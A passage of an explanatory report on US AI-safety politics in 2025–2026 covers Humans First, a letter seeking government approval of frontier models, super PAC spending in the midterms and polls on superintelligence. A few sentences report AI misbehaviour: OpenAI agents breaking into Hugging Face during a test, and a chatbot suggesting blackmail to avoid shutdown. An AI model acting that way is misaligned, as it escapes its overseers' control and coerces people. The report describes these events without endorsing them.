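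Humans First gave up on working with the left a month later and relaunched in April as a conservative organisation, with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that working with the left had been a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the two sides talk and organise differently. Allen left over the split. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be a pipe dream, but that he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe". McCoy helped set up a separate group for the left and then departed as well.

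Transformer attributes much of the change to criticism from the right. Trump distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats, and he listens to some of the critics, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. If that is right, the people who complained that Humans First was not really conservative helped make it conservative. Its new advisers and staff included two former Trump campaign workers and a woman who had signed papers certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

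### Is it astroturf?

An astroturf campaign looks like a spontaneous citizens' movement, but other people organise and pay for it. Jordan Schachtel makes the fullest case that Humans First is one in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier. He calls it a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists disguised so that conservatives would accept their policies. His evidence is that the founders worked at the Center for AI Safety, that the group's website didn't mention them, and that Coefficient Giving had given the Center more than $12 million. He also says that before the relaunch nearly everyone on the group's Instagram account worked for organisations aligned with effective altruism. Schachtel himself advises Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and doesn't disclose its donors.

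In *Fake MAGA?*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien adds that Humans First used Action Network, organising software that its makers reserve for progressive causes. He points out that one organiser came from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, and that another had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. These details fit the group as it was in March. But the group's "nonpartisan" label came before its "America First" position, so Berrien is wrong to treat the label as a retreat from that position.

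Kremer replied in May that she had taken no money from Moskovitz and didn't know who he was. She also said that he had given nothing to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already separate from it when she joined. She may well have taken no money from him directly, because any money of his would have reached her group through the Center. "Several years" is a stretch, because Open Philanthropy gave the Center over $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and the last of those grants may have been only about two years old. The separation was also incomplete. In the summer of 2026 Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the Center's loan, and she would not say how large it was. Because the loan was still unpaid after the group changed its politics, and its size is unknown, it is hard to tell apart from a gift. Humans First did not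 answer a question about other funders.

The charge fits the launch fairly well. AI-safety professionals planned, registered and financed the group, and looked for a conservative to lead half of it. But the Center did not invent the conservatives' fears, as Schachtel admits. He writes that the people behind the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them." He is referring to Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who had been talking about transhumanism for years. If he is right that their views came before the coalition, Sacks is wrong, at least about the populist right.

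By the summer the charge fitted less well. In July more than 30 people marched through heavy rain and wildfire smoke in Kenilworth, New Jersey, to protest against a data centre, during a national day of protest that Humans First had called. Most of those Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First except its name. Renee Spaziani, who had helped to organise the event, learned only that day that Kremer had played a part in the rally of 6 January. Her neighbours were already arguing against data centres at council meetings without any donor's prompting. But they were trying to stop a data centre, so their protest is very little evidence of how many conservatives fear superintelligence.

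Some of the group's opponents accuse it of being both dangerous and fake. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the industry's largest political fund, compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because donors who wanted a front group would be better served by a more obedient leader.

Kremer's later demands are another reason to doubt that the donors control her. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" calling for export controls and visa restrictions, first reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Many AI-safety advocates also want to keep advanced chips from China, so the export controls could have come from either side. The visa restrictions sound much more like Bannon. Kremer also told Fox News that foreign nationals at AI companies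 were a threat to national security, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The Center for AI Safety seems unlikely to have asked her to say this, since AI-safety organisations employ many foreigners themselves.

Kremer's independence could become a problem for the people who helped her start. Jason Hausenloy, who leads the Center's policy work but was speaking for himself, told Transformer that both groups could agree on protecting everyday Americans from decisions by an elite. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, urges AI reformers to put up with "ideological discomfort" because the populist movement is happening anyway. Other advocates preferred a nonpartisan approach. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in the same month as Humans First, recruits from both parties and wants a verifiable international agreement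 not to build AI that people cannot control. Visa restrictions and Bannon's plan to keep Chinese nationals out of American laboratories would make that agreement harder to reach, so AI-safety advocates who welcome Kremer's supporters may one day have to campaign against her platform.

### The letter, the dropped order and the accord

On 15 May 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his supporters, who wanted the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies could release them. The signatories included Bannon and Steinhauser, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counts around three dozen church leaders, more than half of the total. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier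 AI models*, as did Michael Toscano, who had argued at NatCon for an alliance with labour unions.

The letter compares AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which companies cannot use without meeting government rules. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate markets. Gizmodo quotes further concerns about elections and national defence. These concerns are mostly about what people might do with AI. The passages the two outlets quote don't mention AI escaping human control, although several signatories had signed statements about that risk.

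Government approval before release is well suited to preventing misuse, since a criminal can't use a model that the government has kept off the market. It does less to prevent loss of control, which can happen while a system is still inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer during a test, before a rule about releases would have applied.

At the time, Trump was considering a much weaker measure, a draft executive order that would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had written it after Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company feared what criminals would do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the order. On 21 May, Trump postponed the signing indefinitely while executives were already on their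 way to the ceremony. He said he didn't want to risk the United States' lead over China.

Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all telephoned Trump that day, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks no longer worked at the White House, and earlier in the week he had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose the plan. He then argued that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. This prediction is reasonable, because a company that refused the test would look as though it had something to hide, and the signatories of the Humans First letter wanted to make testing compulsory straight away. The administration had also quarrelled over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department already evaluated models that companies shared with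 it, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job.

Kremer blamed the technology companies rather than Trump. She told the news agency AFP, in a report that NDTV carried, that the companies "have built a moat around the White House" and that the president's heart was with the American people. She could hardly have blamed Trump and kept her members, but her answer gave him no reason to fear them. During the NatCon dispute on LessWrong, dr_s had predicted that a movement loyal to Trump would drop the issue if he embraced AI. Kremer instead kept the issue and excused the president, though for the time being the effect on policy was much the same.

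When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Trump blamed such warnings on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) describes how Trump's allies, including the Pentagon, began blaming effective altruists for all kinds of doubts about AI. Ten months after Sacks's post, his theory had become close to an official explanation, but it had also become harder to defend. Anthropic does have ties to effective altruism, but Musk, who had helped stop the testing order only four months before, also supported Amodei's idea. So did Sam Altman and nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies.

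On 29 September, Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Outlaw AI's 'Jim Code' Now*, an editorial in the Chicago Crusader, a Black newspaper, dismisses it as one page with no enforcement.

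| | May letter | Dropped order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks the models** | The government | National security agencies | The companies and an outside auditor |
| **Must companies take part?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Could the government block a release?** | Yes | No | No |

The signatories of the May letter wanted the government to have the power to refuse approval for a model, and the accord does not provide it. The accord has one advantage over their proposal in that internal controls can apply before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's agents got out of control. But it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and it gives no official the right to check.

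Illinois went further than Washington. In July its Democratic governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed what the Crusader calls the country's first law requiring independent AI audits, which start in 2028. The newspaper still complains that auditors will ask only whether AI might end the world, when AI already misidentifies Black faces and denies Black applicants loans. Steinhauser's allies would have welcomed such a law, even with that limit.

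### The money in the midterms

The industry also spent money on politics, mostly through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the largest one, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with over $100 million behind it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Meta set up its own funds for state elections, with a combined $65 million. When it announced its first advertisements, Leading the Future (2025) said its leaders wanted "a smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". This is again the argument for a single set of rules, and it again leaves open what the rules would contain.

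Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported the group's arrival that December. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to the network. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action, the non-profit at the network's centre, had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic. The main opponent of the AI industry's fund therefore got about $40 million from an AI company. Anthropic supports state laws that its rivals dislike, and its critics suspect that it wants rules only large companies can afford to follow.

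Transformer criticised Public First in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its first $20 million to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action would not name. Leading the Future names all its donors, although it also finances a separate advocacy group that doesn't. A network that campaigns for AI companies to be more open can't easily defend keeping its own donors secret, and the secrecy gives people like Sacks a reason to assume the worst. A reader commenting on the article worried instead that Public First was helping MAGA conservatives "with no real commitments to AI Safety" to beat moderate Republicans.

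Neither network talked much about AI. Leading the Future copied a method that cryptocurrency companies had used in 2024, described in Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It advertised about whatever the voters of a district already cared about, such as immigration, and left out the industry. By June the advertisements on both sides were so generic that a viewer could not have guessed who paid for them. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump saying that she "will never let you down", according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). This bears on Sacks's theory, because if money could easily change what Americans think about AI, the richest companies in the country would presumably have bought some advertisements praising it. They seem to have concluded that the subject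 would lose them votes.

The two networks fought each other directly in one race, the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him from the left, saying that he had profited from surveillance technology that his former employer, Palantir, sold to the immigration authorities. Bores said he had quit over that work. One of Palantir's founders helped fund the campaign against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, but he lost in June. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected an outspoken champion of AI regulation.

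The victory came with a backlash. Many OpenAI employees were furious, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among Leading the Future's donors, said in October that he would not give again. Two Democratic operatives founded another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, with support from union members, AI-safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

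NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results from November, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates for Congress it backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Elected** | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of the time and Public First 59 per cent, but the comparison overstates the industry's success, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without help. Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. Its largest failure was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for protecting children online. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on Graham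 at more than $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, count $4.8 million, including money from a newer fund closely linked to the network. Republicans in competitive House districts in North Carolina and Montana also lost after Leading the Future had spent over $500,000 on each, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Public First helped elect two state legislators who had written major AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Democrats' landslide probably deserves more of the credit than he gave it. Carson's network and Leading the Future had both largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election, Miller and colleagues report, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres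 without much help from either. Both funds were also small compared with Musk's personal spending of more than $445 million on the election.

The winning candidates did not necessarily agree with the people who had paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican who became governor-elect of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI laws. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails because AI "could also destroy our kids".

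Public First did worst in the races where its success might have helped the populist right. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several of the Republicans Public First supported lost. Most of its winning candidates were Democrats. The Republican losses will hurt it in the next Congress, where Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a bill. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election. The industry needs only 41 senators to block a bill.

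## What polls show by party and religion

An AI bill will need votes from Republican senators, who have reason to ask what their voters think. About half of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI, though since 2025 the share of Democrats who feel this way has passed the Republican share. Pollsters have asked about superintelligence much less often than about AI in general, and the best-known poll on it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited.

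### How the parties changed places

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats, counting independents with the party they lean towards, were more concerned than excited. About one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited.

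Pew put the same question to 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The overall figure barely moved, from 50 to 52 per cent, but the parties had separated. The full series comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026):

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
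|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Republicans** | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| **Democrats** | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

The parties were nearly tied in 2025 because Democrats' concern was overtaking Republicans'. Republicans had been more worried in every earlier year, by 13 points in 2023. Since then, moderates in both parties have hardly changed, but concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Conservative Republicans, the people Steve Bannon broadcasts to, became less concerned while he was warning them. Most of them don't listen to *War Room*, though, and its regular audience may have become more concerned.

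Perhaps voters follow the president, as dr_s predicted on LessWrong. In March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats said they did. More Democrats trusted the European Union to do this than trusted the United States.

But the dates don't fit the prediction very well. Republican concern had already fallen four points by 2024, before Trump took office again, and it fell only one point in the year to June 2026, when his administration was strongly promoting AI. Most of the new gap comes from Democrats. They may be reacting against Trump too, or they may have become more pessimistic about work. In 2024, 58 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 75 per cent of Democrats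 and 68 per cent of Republicans did, so Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to accept the populist right's economic argument.

Pollsters found much wider gaps between the parties that autumn. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

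Part of the difference from Pew's seven-point gap may be real, since Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax four days before YouGov began interviewing, but part surely comes from the questions. Pew asks only which of two feelings is stronger, while YouGov's figure includes only people who called the risks "very serious". A Republican who feels uneasy about AI at work might give Pew the worried answer and YouGov a milder one.

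### The poll behind Tegmark's 95 per cent

Unlike the questions above, those in the Future of Life Institute's poll mentioned superintelligence. The institute published the poll three days before the statement calling for a prohibition. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

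Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such systems could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The description is fairly balanced, although the sentence about weeks is likely to alarm people. The pollster then sorted their answers about how superhuman AI should be developed:

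| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" (the pollster's label) | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder, probably people who were not sure | about 4% |

(The second, fourth and last figures are subtractions from the totals that the pollster and the institute published.)

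Max Tegmark's claim that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence evidently comes from subtracting the 5 per cent who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100. But people who didn't choose the fastest option don't necessarily oppose a race. The 95 per cent includes the ambiguous group, the people who gave no opinion, and the 11 per cent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, in which companies normally compete.

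Tegmark could answer that a race means putting speed first, and that only 5 per cent asked for speed. That supports the claim that few Americans want a race, but not the claim that 95 per cent reject one. Opposition was still strong, with 64 per cent clearly objecting to developing superhuman AI under present conditions, four times the 16 per cent who accepted it.

The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), goes further and says that only 5 per cent support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Answers to another question in the same poll contradict this. When Bryson Gillette asked separately about unrestricted development, 39 per cent of the people who knew least about AI supported it. That group made up 15 per cent of the sample, so those supporters alone were about 6 per cent of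 everyone interviewed. Support was also 39 per cent among daily users of AI, and 52 per cent among people who work in AI.

The 73 per cent for robust regulation comes from another question, in which people rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. That share supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12 per cent opposed it. Support was about as high for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing first, and 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause, although governments regulate most software very lightly. Given these totals, more than a third of respondents must have supported both the pharmaceutical and software approaches. They wanted AI regulated but had no settled view on how, which is reasonable for people who had just read about it.

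In the press release for the statement, Hardin describes the 64 per cent who objected to superhuman AI as wanting scientific agreement on safety first. That figure combines the 34 per cent who held this view with the 30 per cent who said superhuman AI should never be developed. Both groups would support the same prohibition today, but convincing evidence of safety from engineers would divide them, as it might divide Yoshua Bengio and Johnnie Moore. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban has no end date, so it better suits those who said never.

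Opposition to superhuman AI did not follow party lines in October 2025. The 64 per cent who opposed it were ideologically similar to the country as a whole, although Republicans made up 47 per cent of the people willing to let companies go ahead. Age mattered more than party. Opponents in the institute's poll were disproportionately over 55, and supporters were disproportionately under 35. Yet in Pew's 2026 survey, 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. The surveys are nine months apart, so young people may have changed their minds. Some may also dislike AI in their daily lives, or fear for a first job, without wanting to stop the most advanced research.

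Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of those who scored highest, 72 per cent opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. This is consistent with Geoffrey Miller's claim to national conservatives that people worry more the more they know about AI. But the test gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so it partly rewarded the belief that AI is dangerous. Self-described advanced or expert users were more willing than average to let companies proceed. They may be overrating themselves, or they may have the kind of knowledge that people who build AI have. Arepo told Miller that those people don't despair of AI.

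### Polls from other sponsors

The AI Policy Institute, which also wants stricter rules, got a similar result some years earlier. In its poll, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The 21 per cent is probably a better guide to how settled opinion is than the Future of Life Institute's 4 per cent, because that institute briefed respondents before asking them.

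Letting people say they are unsure can change a poll's main result. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute reported that 72 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares this with a survey on AI, morality and sentience from the same year, in which only 49 per cent said the pace was too fast, 30 per cent said it was fine, 2.5 per cent said it was too slow and 19 per cent were uncertain.

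In the AP-NORC poll of autumn 2026, 64 per cent of respondents answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The "too fast" share was about four points higher than in the 2023 survey, if we exclude the 2023 respondents who were uncertain, which raises that year's figure to 60 per cent. Including them makes the increase 15 points, but the comparison is then uneven because the AP-NORC answers add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost nobody uncertain.

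Wording matters at least as much when the subject is extinction. Political scientists reported in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 56 per cent of Americans polled in April 2025 worried AI would threaten the future of humanity. A month earlier, YouGov had found 37 per cent concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race on earth. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 19 points in a month. Someone who thinks AI will put most people out of work, or fill public life with lies, can say it threatens humanity's future without expecting human extinction.

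University pollsters, who have less at stake than the advocates, largely agree with them that the public wants regulation. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary" of leaving AI unconstrained. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities in both parties said the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

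Academic pollsters describe public opinion in calmer terms. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, days after the Future of Life Institute's interviews ended, and reported "mixed views" about AI's risks and benefits. The institute's respondents also had mixed views. Two-thirds thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. The institute's stake in the issue shows more in the results it chose to publicize than in the answers it collected.

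The Wisconsin researchers found that AI was "not a polarized issue" but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. This difference could be a problem for the statement on superintelligence, because one of its two conditions is a "broad scientific consensus". In the institute's poll, 20 per cent of people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, including 29 per cent of conservatives and 31 per cent of Republican women. These people might not believe scientists who declared a superintelligence safe, or those who call it dangerous.

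The AI companies don't seem to have published a poll on superintelligence, though one would make a useful comparison. Their political funds presumably tested the subject with voters before leaving it out of most of their advertisements.

### Widespread worry, uncertain weight

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most Democrats and Republicans agreed on both. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, which is the White House's main reason for refusing to slow down.

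AP-NORC let respondents call every goal important and didn't ask how much growth or convenience they would give up for any of them. "Human control" is also vague enough to cover a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis. The figure is therefore weak evidence of public support for prohibiting superintelligence.

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies public attitudes to AI, found that existential risk ranked lowest when people compared their worries about AI. The Future of Life Institute, however, says that extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power were the strongest reasons people gave against advanced AI. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction is a good reason not to build something and still worry more about their job. The institute's respondents also rated each risk separately. Extinction came joint first, but all six risks of superhuman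 AI scored between 61 and 66 per cent.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was his job, since he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people, but only to say that he didn't know where AI would end up and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Pollsters would count him as worried about loss of control, but he didn't sound likely to change his vote over it.

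Polls suggest that a voter worried about AI would have had trouble finding a party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped to deal with it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation, doubted that Democrats would do better, although she said "maybe they would definitely tout it". A politician of either party could still win over people like her, but published polls don't measure how many votes that would bring, and they offer little evidence of how AI compares with prices or immigration when Americans choose a candidate.

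### Are religious Americans more opposed?

No national survey appears to have broken down opinions on superintelligence by denomination or church attendance. Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed the statement as evangelical leaders, but the share of evangelicals who agree with them is unknown. Researchers have mostly asked people how religious they are and what they think of AI in general.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). The sample came from a commercial panel, not a random draw, but it matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Respondents rated their own religiosity and their worry about eight possible outcomes, each on a seven-point scale. The outcomes included a robot doctor for cancer, faked election photographs, conscious robots and kitten-shaped robots that teach small children to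 read.

Palm and colleagues then estimated how strongly each trait was associated with concern after controlling for the others, including party, sex, education and use of ChatGPT. Concern rose by 0.08 points with each step up the religiosity scale, so the most religious people scored about half a point higher than the least religious. This difference is modest but larger than the quarter-point gap between women and men. Being a Republican or a Democrat had no detectable association with concern.

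Although religious people were more worried, they were just as likely as others to support further development of AI and to think its benefits outweighed its risks. The ministers who wrote to Trump a year later held a similar mix of worry and support. But the survey's eight outcomes did not include extinction or an AI that escapes human control, so the survey doesn't show whether religious people would oppose superintelligence while supporting other AI.

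Palm and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. A study of Polish university students found that strong believers were more prone to fear AI. An American study found nearly the opposite: thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. A third study, covering 68 countries, suggested that exposure to robots and AI may weaken religion. If so, some of the link between faith and worry about AI could arise because such exposure makes people both less religious and less worried. Palm and colleagues controlled for ChatGPT use, but this only partly accounts for the effect of exposure.

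Only one study measures anything close to the religious objection to building a rival to humanity. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults about AI that could perceive and feel from its own point of view. Of these adults, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31 per cent disagreed. While 66 per cent wanted immediate regulation, 31 per cent wanted governments to ban these systems and 41 per cent did not. Evidently some people who think developers should never build these systems still don't want governments to ban them. The same may be true among the 30 per cent who told the Future of Life Institute's pollster that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

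The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of whether religiosity predicted people's main answers, but they don't discuss the results in the main paper. Even a strong link would be weak evidence of how religious people view superintelligence, because whether an AI can feel is a separate question from how powerful it is. The Vatican denies that AI can have an inner life, so a Catholic who agrees might dismiss the idea of AI feelings and still want superintelligence stopped.

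This evidence doesn't show how much of Republican voters' concern is religious and how much is political. The published party figures from Pew, AP-NORC and YouGov don't separate churchgoers from other Republicans. Palm and colleagues separated religiosity from party, but they interviewed people in 2024, before Trump, Bannon and the ministers had given believers and Republicans competing signals about AI. Their scale also doesn't distinguish devout white evangelicals from devout Black Baptists. Most white evangelicals vote Republican and most Black Protestants vote Democratic, so a survey comparing their views on superintelligence would be a good way to find out whether church or party matters more.

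## Experiments on how framing changes attitudes

Since 2024, several researchers have tested whether warnings about AI change attitudes by controlling who hears them. A survey alone could show how many churchgoers fear superintelligence, but not whether a sermon or an episode of *War Room* made them afraid. The researchers have learned a fair amount about warnings about jobs and extinction, but very little about religious language or partisan messengers, which set the campaign of 2025 and 2026 apart from earlier ones.

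### Why polls and view counts are not enough

In the Pew Research Center polls, Republicans became less concerned about AI while Steve Bannon was warning them about it. His warnings may have had no effect, or concern might have fallen further without them, and the polls can't show which. In the daily tracking in *Support for AI Development* (2024), average Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Perhaps people like a powerful technology more when their own side is in power, but the timing alone can't prove that either.

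Changing the wording of a question can also change the level of support without changing anyone's mind. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 per cent of likely voters would ban a local data centre when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent would when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

Campaigners who make videos tend to count views instead of measuring attitudes. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and it did poorly. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title and got 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This is good evidence that the word "murder" attracts clicks, but it doesn't show whether the video changed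 viewers' beliefs.

A survey experiment avoids these problems by choosing at random who sees the message. Researchers might recruit 2,000 people, show half of them a warning about superintelligence and the other half nothing or something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment should give both halves about the same number of Republicans, churchgoers and people who were already worried, and both are exposed to the same news. If their answers still differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference. But participants read a message they might otherwise have scrolled past, and nobody argues against it. They usually answer within minutes, so the measured effect may fade within days.

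### How many people a party comparison takes

Suppose about half of the 2,000 respondents support a superintelligence prohibition, with 1,000 people in each group. The standard error of the message's effect, which is how far chance alone would typically move the result, is then √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. Researchers usually want an effect about twice as large as its standard error before they accept that it isn't zero, so they would take an observed shift of five points seriously, but not one of three.

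Comparing the parties is much harder. If half the sample is Republican and half Democratic, each party has only 500 people who read the message and 500 who didn't, and the standard error of the effect within each party is 3.2 points. The difference between the two effects contains both errors, so its standard error is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points. Researchers therefore can't tell a difference below about 9 points from zero. An invented result shows how easily a campaign could go wrong:

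| | Effect of message (points) | Standard error | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Republicans** | +7 | 3.2 | +1 to +13 |
| **Democrats** | +2 | 3.2 | −4 to +8 |
| **Difference** | 5 | 4.5 | −4 to +14 |

The message had a clear effect on Republicans and no clear effect on Democrats, but the campaign couldn't conclude that it works better on Republicans, because the range in the last row includes zero. The campaign would need 8,000 people to measure the difference between the parties as precisely as the overall effect. A campaign that tries several messages on a dozen kinds of voter will also find some large gaps by chance.

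### Jobs, children and a real incident

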